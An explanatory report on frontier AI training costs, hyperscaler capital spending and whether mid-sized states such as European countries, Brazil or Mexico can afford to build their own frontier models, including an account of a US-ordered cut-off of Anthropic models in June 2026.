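# Frontier AI training budgets and what middle powers can afford

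## What is being compared

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A few American laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of these models, and the largest of them spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing. The cloud companies that supply the computing spend hundreds of billions. The governments of mid-sized states such as India, South Korea, France and the United Kingdom also announce AI programmes worth billions. Whether such a state could pay for frontier models, and keep paying, depends first on which of these figures one compares. Some cover a few months of work on one model, some cover a year of rented computing, and some cover buildings and machines that will run for years. Others are pledges that include money from other parties.

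### How a model is made

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and software adjusts the values after each error. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it on examples of good answers and reinforcing whatever leads to success on tasks such as programming problems. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or for the laboratory's own staff.

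All of this happens on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and people in the field call the capacity of such chips "compute". Pretraining and post-training of the version that the company releases make up the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, price such a run from the amount of arithmetic in it:

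$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{total operations}}{\text{peak speed of a chip} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price of a chip-hour}$$

Peak speed is in operations per second, and the 3600 converts seconds to hours. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. For pretraining, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Their standard chip is Nvidia's H800, which peaks at just under 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 25% utilisation, a hypothetical run of 10²⁶ operations on H800s needs about 112 million chip-hours (50,000 chips for a little over three months). At $2 an hour, it costs about $225 million. Across the two assumed ranges, the cost of the same run varies from $120 million to $560 million. So even someone who knew exactly how many operations a run took could misjudge its cost by a factor of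 two. Post-training adds to the uncertainty, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate long answers, and chips run further below their peak speed during generation.

### From one run to a year

The formula covers chip time for the final, successful training run. Before that run, a laboratory tests ideas at small and medium scale, generates synthetic training data and trains models that it never releases. Research compute is all the computing a laboratory uses to develop models, including final runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, another Chinese company. These shares are rough. The Chinese totals come from stock-market filings, but OpenAI's comes from investor documents that journalists saw, and Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimates, warns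 against relying on those documents completely. Still, final runs were a minority of the spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size.

Experiments cost so much because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and, as Epoch AI notes, checking takes a lot of compute. A company behind the frontier might save part of this cost by copying what the leaders have already shown to work. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a conclusion from three cases. For anyone pricing a state programme, "the cost of training a frontier model" can therefore mean two sums that differ by a factor of ten.

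A laboratory's yearly computing bill is larger still, because it covers inference as well as research. The split between the two varies. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between them in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent most of its computing bill for the first half of 2026 on research and less than a third on serving customers. Inference, unlike research, brings in money from customers. A state that trained a model and gave it away would have a smaller bill than a laboratory with hundreds of millions of users, but no sales to offset it.

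A laboratory also has to pay researchers, sales staff and lawyers, so its total costs are higher than its computing bill. Epoch AI used projections Anthropic made in late 2025 to estimate that the company's expenses for that year were $9.7 billion, about 70% of which was for compute.

### Rent and capital spending

The biggest spending figures in the news come from the hyperscalers, the companies that own cloud data centres on the largest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and a few others. These figures are for capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Capex includes the full price of an asset when the company buys it, however long the asset stays in use. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a data centre that draws one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion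 up front and then $0.9 billion a year to run. Spending in any single year is therefore a poor guide to the data centre's average annual cost over its lifetime.

Capex is a poor measure of frontier training for two further reasons. First, much of the equipment does other work, such as running cloud customers' software or selecting advertisements. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Second, some of the spending adds no capacity. Fortune (2026) reported that new chips do so much more per unit of electricity that hyperscalers replace a large part of their equipment every year just to keep up.

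The most common mistake is to add a hyperscaler's capex to a laboratory's computing bill. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it, and the owner recovers its capex from the rent. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre and rents all of it to one laboratory for $3 billion a year over five years. The laboratory pays $15 billion. The owner recovers its $10 billion, pays perhaps $1 billion for electricity and upkeep, and has $4 billion left for interest and profit. Adding the two companies' figures gives $25 billion of AI spending, but only $11 billion went to building and running the data centre.

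Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own models, then agreed to rent all of it, along with part of a second site, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. The chips appear in xAI's capital spending and the rent in Anthropic's computing bill. Epoch AI also has to decide which company to credit when it counts chips instead of dollars. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns capacity to whoever uses it, so capacity that Google rents to Anthropic does not count towards Google DeepMind.

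Investment can lead to the same money being counted a third time. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, hold stakes in it and buy its products. A dollar that Amazon invests in Anthropic may come back to Amazon as rent and then help pay for chips, so adding up the investment, the rent and the capex would be wrong.

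Forlini's headline figure is yet another kind, a compute commitment, which is a contract to pay for capacity in later years. Some of Anthropic's contracts run for as long as 20 years. The company's actual computing cost in the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion. A commitment is more binding than a plan, because Anthropic owes much of the money even if it needs little of the computing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts this risk with the freedom of Anthropic's customers to leave at short notice.

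A state that wanted to train models would face the same choice between renting and building. Comparing the two requires expressing the cost of building as a yearly figure. Spread evenly over five years, the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre comes to $7.6 billion a year, or $8.5 billion with running costs but before interest. The five-year period is an assumption, and it is too long for some chips and far too short for the building itself.

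### What governments count

A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that is neither the United States nor China. Chatham House, a London policy institute, makes the same distinction in its study of national AI strategies. It classes those two countries as AI superpowers and lists sixteen middle powers, from Canada and Japan to Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, plus the European Union. Because member states pay for much of the EU's budget, money that Germany contributes and the EU then spends on computing should be counted only once.

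The most a middle power could spend is set by its fiscal capacity, which is what it can raise through taxes, borrowing and its own assets without a fiscal crisis. That sum is far larger than any AI budget and much harder to measure, because it depends on existing debt, interest rates and what voters would give up. Governments use several kinds of figures for the smaller amount they have decided to spend.

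The firmest funding commitment is an appropriation, which is money that a legislature has authorised for a purpose, though ministries can still fail to spend it. A multi-year pledge is weaker because many parliaments approve spending one year at a time and a later government can drop the plan. Little can be concluded from South Korea's June 2025 announcement of $75 billion for "sovereign" AI until the yearly budgets follow.

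A loan lets the borrower buy chips at once but has to be repaid, so it costs the state the interest it forgoes plus any money it never recovers. A guarantee is a promise to repay someone else's loan if the borrower defaults. If the state guarantees $1 billion and the chance of a total loss is one in ten, the expected cost is $100 million, though in most cases the treasury pays nothing. Loans and guarantees can both help a company build a data centre, but neither is comparable to a grant of the same size.

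Mobilised investment is the loosest of all, because it adds private money that the government hopes to attract to the public money that it will spend. Saudi Arabia's national strategy, for instance, aims to attract at least $20 billion. Some of the private money may pay for a data centre that a foreign company owns and uses for its own customers' work. According to Chatham House, the British government distinguishes between computing that the state owns or allocates, computing that private companies own on British soil, and computing that foreign partners provide abroad. A minister can assign only the first kind to training a national model.

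Comparisons between headline totals leave all this out. Chatham House compares the EU's €20 billion for computing infrastructure with the $500 billion for Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project, and puts the EU figure at about 5% of Stargate's. That is a fair rough guide to scale, but both figures are announced totals for several years, so the ratio doesn't show what either side pays in any one year.

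### Rules of comparison, with an example

A few rules bring the two sides onto the same footing.

- Divide a multi-year programme by its years, unless a budget shows what falls in each. Laboratories' bills are yearly, and a five-year total looks five times too large beside them.
- Convert at market exchange rates. Economists often compare countries at purchasing-power parity, which allows for lower local prices and makes India's economy, for one, look several times larger. That is right for wages and wrong for Nvidia chips, which cost about the same in dollars everywhere. The market rate does understate what a poorer state can do with local engineers and builders, but chips take most of the money.
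- Take out money for chip factories, broadband and general digital services, and then look at how much of the AI money pays for computing. A chip factory may be an excellent investment, but it does not train a model.
- Keep public cash, loans and guarantees, and hoped-for private money on separate lines.
- Compare what is left with a price of the same kind: one final run, one year of research compute, or one year of all computing at a leading laboratory.

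A hypothetical state has a currency, the crown, that trades at 80 US cents. Its government announces an AI programme of 10 billion crowns over five years.

| Step | Taken out (billion crowns) | Left (billion crowns) |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | – | 10.0 |
| Private investment the government hopes for | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Guarantees on bank loans | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| A plant for packaging chips | 2.0 | 2.5 |
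| Broadband and online public services | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| AI courses, research grants, help for firms that adopt AI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Computing time for universities and start-ups | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Half a billion crowns remains for training a national model, or 100 million crowns ($80 million) a year. The headline figure is worth $8 billion. The hypothetical training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $225 million, nearly three years of the training budget. If that run made up a tenth of the cost of the research behind it, as at OpenAI in 2024, the research would cost $2.25 billion, or 28 years of the training budget.

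The $80 million is how much this government has chosen to spend on training, not how much it could spend. If the country's economy produces $1 trillion a year, $80 million is 0.008% of output, and $2.25 billion would be a little over 0.2%.

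## Three answers to whether a mid-sized state can pay

In the autumn of 2026 European politicians and AI executives argued in public over whether Europe should build frontier models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament on 16 September that Europe could get the most value from frontier technology without developing it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025, when the official line was that European AI was essential to Europe's independence. A month later Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, called leaving frontier models to America and China "a fundamental mistake" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

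Some people on von der Leyen's side think no middle power can afford frontier AI. People on Mensch's side tend to think rich states have the money but lack the will. A third group thinks a laboratory's budget is the wrong benchmark for a state. Each view rests on several premises, and a fact that disproves one may leave the others intact.

### The frontier is out of reach

Anton Leicht makes the fullest case in *Import Imperatives*. A fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, he advises middle powers to import frontier AI rather than do without it. The argument below also includes points from others.

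- 1a. Frontier development takes capital, energy, chips and talent on a scale that only the United States and China have, plus sales large enough to pay for the next model.
- 1b. The bill returns every year, and the target keeps moving.
- 1c. No cheap technical shortcut gets round the need for computing.
- 1d. A state can secure dependable access to models that others build.
- 1e. Most of the economic gain comes from using AI well, whoever builds it.

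The argument depends mostly on premise 1b. A state that spends two years building what the leaders have today ends up with what they had two years earlier. Leicht writes that the most ambitious middle-power projects would only match the capacity America had a year earlier, and that the clusters behind America's present lead are negligible compared with those about to open.

In *Datacenter Delusions* (2025), Leicht roughly estimated the size of most national projects at 100,000 to 500,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit of capacity based on Nvidia's H100 chip. He guessed that the EU's planned "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) and France's own projects would together make up perhaps 2% of the world's supply in early 2027. The United Arab Emirates, with plentiful energy and few political obstacles, might reach 5% to 10% if everything went well. All of them would also have to keep buying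 chips, because chips break and become outdated.

The same essay separates four reasons a state might want its own chips: running AI on a few sensitive tasks, running all the AI that its economy uses, training specialised models, and training frontier models. Each requires different chips, buildings and security. For example, a data centre that handles military secrets needs stronger protection against spies than one that serves a freely downloadable model. Leicht found that most national programmes aimed at none of the four and were heading for what he called "No Man's Land". If that is right, a government can spend a great deal on computing without getting any closer to a frontier model.

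On shortcuts (1c), Leicht answers that more computing also speeds up the search for new methods, and that the big laboratories have brought in new methods several times without losing their lead. Bruegel, a Brussels economics institute, gives Europe the same advice for nearly the opposite reason. It expects rapid convergence, because computing gets more efficient and developers can't stop rivals from "distilling" their models (training a new model on an existing one's answers). On that view, there is little point in a race that nobody can dominate for long.

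The two arguments conflict. If the gap closes as easily as Bruegel expects, following the leaders is cheap and premise 1b is wrong, though staying out of the race may still be wise. Some evidence supports Leicht. A commenter at Silicon Continent, a newsletter on European economic policy, cited an American government evaluation from May 2026 as a sign that Chinese open models, which anyone can download, are falling further behind.

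Premise 1e has the most supporters. Calcara and Bosticco (2025), in a policy brief for a Brussels research centre, argued that the AI market was shifting from infrastructure to applications, and that plans for a complete European AI industry, from chips to software, did not fully account for how limited the EU's resources are. The head of Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI tools to lawyers, also argues that the gains come from using frontier AI. Their case holds even if Europe could pay, as long as the money would do more good elsewhere.

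Access is the weakest point of the position, and Leicht gives it the most thought. He argues that ordinary subscriptions aren't enough, because young companies change their prices and products at will. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements that cover three risks. A state should be able to switch suppliers if prices rise. It should spread its purchases across countries and companies in case suppliers ration capacity, since nobody can stockpile AI output the way states stockpile oil. To prepare for a complete cut-off, it can run some secure data centres of its own and keep a weaker allied developer, such as Mistral, as a fallback. Leicht thought a cut-off unlikely, calling it "a nuclear option" because it would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for years.

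Leicht says that every ambitious attempt to catch up with the frontier has failed "other than perhaps xAI". xAI started late and moved towards the front by spending heavily. But it also had American investors, American land and early access to Nvidia's chips, so its example suggests that money can buy entry but doesn't show how much a government in Europe or Asia would have to spend.

### The money exists and the will does not

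Mensch first argues that by staying out of frontier AI, Europe would repeat the choice it made with the internet, and that it now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. Whoever owns a closed model sets its price, decides what customers may do with it and chooses which versions stay available. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, says some software firms now spend on AI models part of what they used to spend on engineers' salaries, and that without European models this money goes to the United States.

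Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that Europe had two years to act. According to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*, he accused Europeans of absorbing an American story about their decline. In June a group of AI researchers published *Europe 2031*, a fictional account of the next five years in which a European civil servant fails to persuade her superiors to invest. Its argument, as Jahangir (2026) summarises it in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, is that Europe risks economic and political irrelevance if it fails to compete at the frontier.

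The position needs four premises.

- 2a. The cost is within the means of rich states, at least as a group.
- 2b. These states have found comparable sums when they felt threatened.
- 2c. Dependence on foreign models costs more than it seems to, in money, in control and in the risk of losing access.
- 2d. What is missing is a political decision, and delay makes the project dearer.

For 2a, The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026) puts European savings at about €10 trillion, with a large part invested abroad, including in American AI. Von der Leyen has said that the Commission's plans to join up Europe's capital markets could unlock another €470 billion of investment. For 2b, she said in her *State of the Union 2026 Address* that European defence spending had risen by almost 80% in five years. She also said that imported fossil fuels had cost Europe an extra €90 billion since the start of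 the conflict that closed the Strait of Hormuz. That would pay for more than two one-gigawatt data centres, which Epoch AI prices at $38 billion each.

So the sums are realistic, but none of these figures is a budget for AI. The €10 trillion belongs to savers, who put part of it into American companies because they expect better returns there. A government that wants the money has to tax it, borrow it or offer savers a better deal. Households and firms paid much of the €90 billion, and it left them poorer. Defence is the closest parallel, because states decided to spend more and did. But defence ministries had armies to equip and a nearby war to justify the spending, and in the same speech von der Leyen warned of "clear fiscal choices" ahead.

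Both executives also stand to gain. Investors valued Mistral at €21 billion in September 2026, and it plans to raise more capital and increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. Mensch may still be right, but a finance minister should bear in mind that his company is a possible supplier.

Leicht also thinks that allied democracies could together afford a joint project, which he prices at around $500 billion over four years. He sees every other strategy as a bet that American policy stays friendly, that cheaper developers keep up, or that the profits end up with the users. He still doubts that treasuries would agree to borrow for a venture with no clear customers and a good chance of American retaliation. This conflicts less than it seems to with his argument in *Import Imperatives*, which is about what a middle power can sensibly do rather than what a group could do if it were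 frightened enough.

The Silicon Continent commenter co-wrote a proposal for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. The commenter has since moved away from the idea of a publicly funded rival to the frontier laboratories.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, one day after *Europe 2031* came out, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Its other models stayed available. This account comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access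 After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learnt of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards on Fable 5. The company said the technique had found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

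The cut-off lasted less than three weeks, but it weakened premise 1d, that a state can rely on access. *Europe 2031* had set such an event in 2029. Leicht had assumed that America would cut off its allies only in a grave crisis, because doing so would badly damage its own reputation. Instead, officials did it over a disputed flaw in one product, without any quarrel with Europe. No commercial contract could have helped, because the order bound Anthropic by law. A data centre in Europe would not obviously have helped either, because the order depended on the user's nationality and applied both inside and outside the United States.

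Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, called the order a reversal, and the headline of Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) used the phrase "wake-up call". Many Europeans pressed for less dependence on Washington. Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI later this year* reported that the US secretary of state had told diplomats to play down talk of an American "kill switch". Slow access is a milder form of the same weakness. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU had finally received access to the company's strongest system.

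This strengthens the case for building by making 2c much more plausible. It does not strengthen 2a, because a scare does not give a state more resources, though it may make voters more willing to use them. The quick reversal also fits Leicht's point that a cut-off hurts the exporter.

A state that trains its own models is still subject to American export controls, because it needs Nvidia's chips and the same department in Washington controls their export. As Leicht noted in *Datacenter Delusions*, even a country that runs all its AI at home has to keep importing new chips. But a model already trained, on chips already installed, keeps working after an order like that of June 2026, while a subscription stops the same evening. A state that owns its model can therefore keep using it, perhaps for a few years, until the model and the chips are out of date.

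Von der Leyen gave her speech three months after the cut-off and still concluded that Europe does not need to build. Jo Caudron goes further in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, a reply to *Europe 2031*, arguing that no superpower could use AI as a weapon of domination without bringing down the whole world order, including itself. That may be true of a total and lasting cut-off, but it is harder to reconcile with the short, partial one that Washington had just carried out and survived.

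### Company budgets are the wrong yardstick

OpenAI and Anthropic spend what they do partly to serve hundreds of millions of users and partly to stay ahead of each other, and a government may want neither. Joel Christoph's *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (2026) therefore takes a finance ministry's point of view. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, complains that "sovereignty" can justify almost any purchase, and that its loudest advocate, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, sells most of the chips it requires. He proposes that the ministry ask three questions about each item: which stated national objective it serves and through what steps, how much bargaining power it creates and whether the country can use that power, and what the same money would achieve in its next-best use.

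Switzerland's Apertus can serve as an example of the test. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained this language model on public machines and released it openly in September 2025. Training took more than 10 million hours of chip time. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, 10 million hours would cost $15 million to $30 million. For that money, Switzerland got less capability than commercial access would have bought, but it gained more independence from closed suppliers and a model that others can build on. It gained no bargaining power, because anyone can download the model. Christoph would pay for it out of the research budget.

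Christoph's other example is from Japan, where a state-backed fund spent $6 billion in 2024 on JSR, which makes photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that every advanced chip factory needs. That is 200 to 400 times the value of the Apertus computing, and it bought a position in the supply chain that does give leverage. But he is unconvinced by the purchase because Japan could already restrict photoresist exports by law, and had done so to South Korea in 2019 at no cost to the budget. South Korea then found other suppliers, as usually happens when a state uses such leverage. Christoph thinks contracts with several suppliers, joint purchasing, or an offer of land, water and power for data centres may give a state more influence for less money.

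The view comes down to four premises.

- 3a. A laboratory's budget covers things a state can do without, such as serving a mass market and staying in first place.
- 3b. A useful model costs a small fraction of what a frontier model costs.
- 3c. Public spending on AI is worth what it does for a defined objective, compared with other uses of the money.
- 3d. A model behind the frontier can do the tasks that the state cares about.

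Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, tried to put a price on 3b for Brazil and Mexico. They set the computing for one training run at 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary sums that chips perform. The figure follows DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. A standard rule of thumb is six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a fragment of text. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

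$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

That is about 3% of the hypothetical run of 10²⁶ operations that would cost $225 million to rent.

Malagon and colleagues compare two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the older A100, on schedules of 90 and 150 days. They calculate the number of chips from the chip-hours needed and the length of the schedule, assuming that chips reach 55.2% of their peak speed. They price an H100 at $33,000 and an A100 at $12,000, plus 30% for the rest of the equipment. Brazil charges a 16% import duty and Mexico charges none. The researchers then check each design against three ceilings: 50,000 chips, for American export controls; 10 megawatts of power; and $52 million, taken from the first year's investment in a Mexican internet-access programme.

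A mid-sized state can afford every design. The H100 versions cost $8 million to $14 million. The A100 versions cost $19 million to $32 million because the older chip, though cheaper, is about six times slower. Electricity costs less than $0.4 million for every design. A longer schedule needs fewer chips, so a government short of hardware can take more time instead of buying more chips.

The published costs do not quite follow from the study's own formula, however. Brazil's import duty has left no trace in them.

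| Chips and schedule | Chips needed | Published hardware cost, both countries ($m) | Formula, Mexico ($m) | Formula, Brazil ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 349 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 17.4 |
| H100, 150 days | 210 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| A100, 90 days | 2,240 | 32.3 | 34.9 | 40.5 |
| A100, 150 days | 1,344 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 24.3 |

These corrections change little, and the assumed chip speed matters more. Malagon and colleagues use the H100's peak speed for low-precision arithmetic, which is twice the figure Denain and Wu use for the similar H800, and assume the chips reach over half of it. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% of peak. At 25% of the lower peak, the run needs about 3.4 million chip-hours, or about 1,560 chips for 90 days. Buying those chips would cost $67 million, which exceeds the $52 million ceiling, but the 150-day schedule would stay under it at about $40 million. Renting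 the same hours at $2 each would cost under $7 million. Large middle-income states can afford any of these amounts.

The study's omissions are bigger than any of this. It prices only the hardware and power for a single run that works at the first attempt, leaving out salaries, data collection and experiments. If the final run takes a tenth of the research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, a state that owns 350 chips would need about 900 days, or two and a half years, to complete both the experiments and the final run, and frontier models would improve in the meantime.

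### Whether a model behind the frontier is enough

Malagon and colleagues call their target a "strategically sufficient" model, which they define as good enough for education, legal reasoning, administration and local languages. They did not test a model on any of those jobs. The main objection to their position is that a cheap model may fail at the jobs that justified the spending.

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* gives three reasons why weaker AI may not be enough. Firms that use it may lose customers to rivals with stronger AI, as in high-speed share trading, where a lead of microseconds justifies huge investments. Public offices may be overwhelmed by legal challenges and filings written by other people's AI. And attackers will use models close to the best, which they will steal, jailbreak or download. A model that helps a tax office by answering questions about Brazilian tax law in good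 Portuguese does little to protect a bank whose attackers have a model two years newer. Leicht admits that these are guesses about where AI is going and that not every task needs the best model.

Whether 3d is true depends on what the model is for. It is very likely true for translating court records. It is probably false for defence against hacking, and governments tend to cite security when they ask for money. Insurance against a cut-off falls in between. A weaker national model would have been of little use in June 2026, because Anthropic's older models kept running, but it would have been very useful if Washington had blocked all American models.

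Leicht also warns that a government that has put a few hundred million into a trailing national champion finds it hard to admit failure, and may protect the company by forcing officials and firms to use its products. He says French civil servants spend the first five minutes of each meeting trying to log into a home-grown video service that doesn't work, then switch to the phone. The cost of following may not stay low either. Suppose that staying a fixed distance behind the leaders takes a fifth of what they spend. If the leaders' spending rises from $20 billion to $60 billion a year, the follower's rises from $4 billion to $12 billion, and most of the customers still go to the leaders.

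Nicole Lemke, who studies AI policy at the European think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that Europe doesn't have to win the scaling race but does need enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its advantage in applications. This middle position is sensible but leaves open how much depth is enough and what it costs each year.

### The cruxes

Part of the dispute is over whether a given task needs a frontier model, which depends mostly on the task. The rest depends on financial facts.

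- **The true cost.** If one final run is enough to produce a competitive model, many middle powers can pay for it and premise 1a is in trouble. If it takes a year of research computing, or everything that a leading laboratory runs, the list of states gets short. The answer also decides how much 3a is worth, since it shows what share of a laboratory's bill a state could really skip.
- **The sums committed.** Public cash for training models may turn out to be a tiny part of the headline programmes. Mensch would take that as proof of 2d, a failure of will. It would fit equally well with governments that have looked at the price and sensibly declined, so the figure matters only next to what they could spend.
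- **Fiscal room.** Premises 2a and 2b need states that can borrow or tax for AI on top of defence, pensions and energy. A state may be able to manage that for one year and not for five.
- **Cost growth.** If the bill outruns the economy for long, 1b wins in the end, whatever a state can afford today. A slower rise, or fast-falling prices for any fixed level of ability, would help the followers and strengthen 3b.
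- **Pooling.** Several states together can pay what one cannot, which is why 2a speaks of a group. They would also have to agree on who hosts the machines, who runs the laboratory and who may use the model, and the time that takes is expensive if the target is moving.

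## How much hyperscalers spend, and how much of it trains frontier models

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025 and expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Most of this money pays for things other than developing frontier models, though commentators often compare such sums with national AI programmes, as Chatham House did with Stargate.

### Company by company

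Amazon spent $128 billion of the 2025 total (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet spent around $90 billion, a figure that a Morgan Stanley analyst used in an interview with Alphabet's finance chief, which Alphabet published. That leaves roughly $190 billion for Microsoft and Meta. The table's 2026 figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which compiled them from the companies' results. The January figure for Microsoft is an estimate.

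| Company | Spent July–September 2026 ($bn) | January guidance for 2026 ($bn) | Late-October guidance for 2026 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140 or more | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Together | 210.2 | 630–660 | 720–740 |

The four companies measure spending differently. Amazon's total includes spending on robots and satellites. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of its spending in the latest quarter. Fitzgerald writes "over 73%", which doesn't match his own dollar figures. His quarterly figure for Amazon also includes finance leases, while the company's $220 billion forecast covers only cash spending.

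Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so the quarter that ended in September 2026 was the first of its fiscal 2027. The $170 billion that its finance chief, Amy Hood, gave for full-year capital spending was for calendar 2026, as Herrera (2026) makes clear in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. The headline of a Chinese news item, TMTPost's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长*, goes on to give the figure as if it were for fiscal 2027.

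Capex also depends on how a company classifies its leases. Microsoft records the full value of a finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase, as capex on the day the lease begins. An operating lease is ordinary rent and never appears in capex. In July, Microsoft raised its estimate of how long its data centres would last from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease now covers 60% of a building's expected life instead of all of it, so more of the company's future leases will be operating leases. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) lowered its 2026 capex forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion for this reason alone, without cancelling any investment. It later cut the forecast to $170 billion because outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late.

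Higher prices have also pushed the totals up. On its April call, Microsoft (2026) attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion it then planned to spend, or 13%, to higher component prices. Hood said in July that rising prices were affecting everybody similarly. If they made up the same share of the other three companies' spending, they would account for about $95 billion of the combined 2026 total, and growth at constant component prices would be about 55% instead of 78%. This is a rough guess based on one company's figure. A government ordering servers would face the same price rises with less bargaining power.

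The totals exclude some spending on new data centres. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the sites starting in 2028 and 2029. Its partners are funding the other $33 billion or so. Fitzgerald wasn't sure whether even Meta's 20% would appear in its reported capex.

Hyperscalers spend most of the money on equipment that wears out or becomes outdated quickly. Alphabet spent about 65% of its latest infrastructure investment on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. Roughly three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending for the quarter went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

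### Forecasts for 2027

By the end of October, none of the four had given investors a combined or detailed budget for 2027. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. TMTPost reported that Microsoft expected its capex to grow faster in the first half of 2027, partly because of the late deliveries.

Fitzgerald's own forecast is that the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027 unless something slows the AI market. That would be about 37% more than in 2026, so the growth rate would halve. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, gives $300 billion for Alphabet alone but doesn't say who forecast it.

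In May, Epoch AI also forecast "perhaps $1 trillion" for 2027, but for AI capex across the whole industry. That figure excludes the four companies' non-AI investments and includes AI spending by everyone else, so the two forecasts don't confirm each other. Both could prove too high, since Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

### Who uses the machines

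Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It compared how much compute each developer used with how much was running worldwide, both measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls its estimates for the developers more tentative than its usual data.

OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest to estimate because the company has published the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked out which chips OpenAI was probably using and estimated from the power figures that it had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, 17 times as many as in 2023. Power capacity grew only nine or ten times over the same period because newer chips do more computation per watt.

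OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025. If its capacity grew evenly through the year from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, it paid about $1.70 per chip-hour, within the range of rental prices that Denain and Wu assume.

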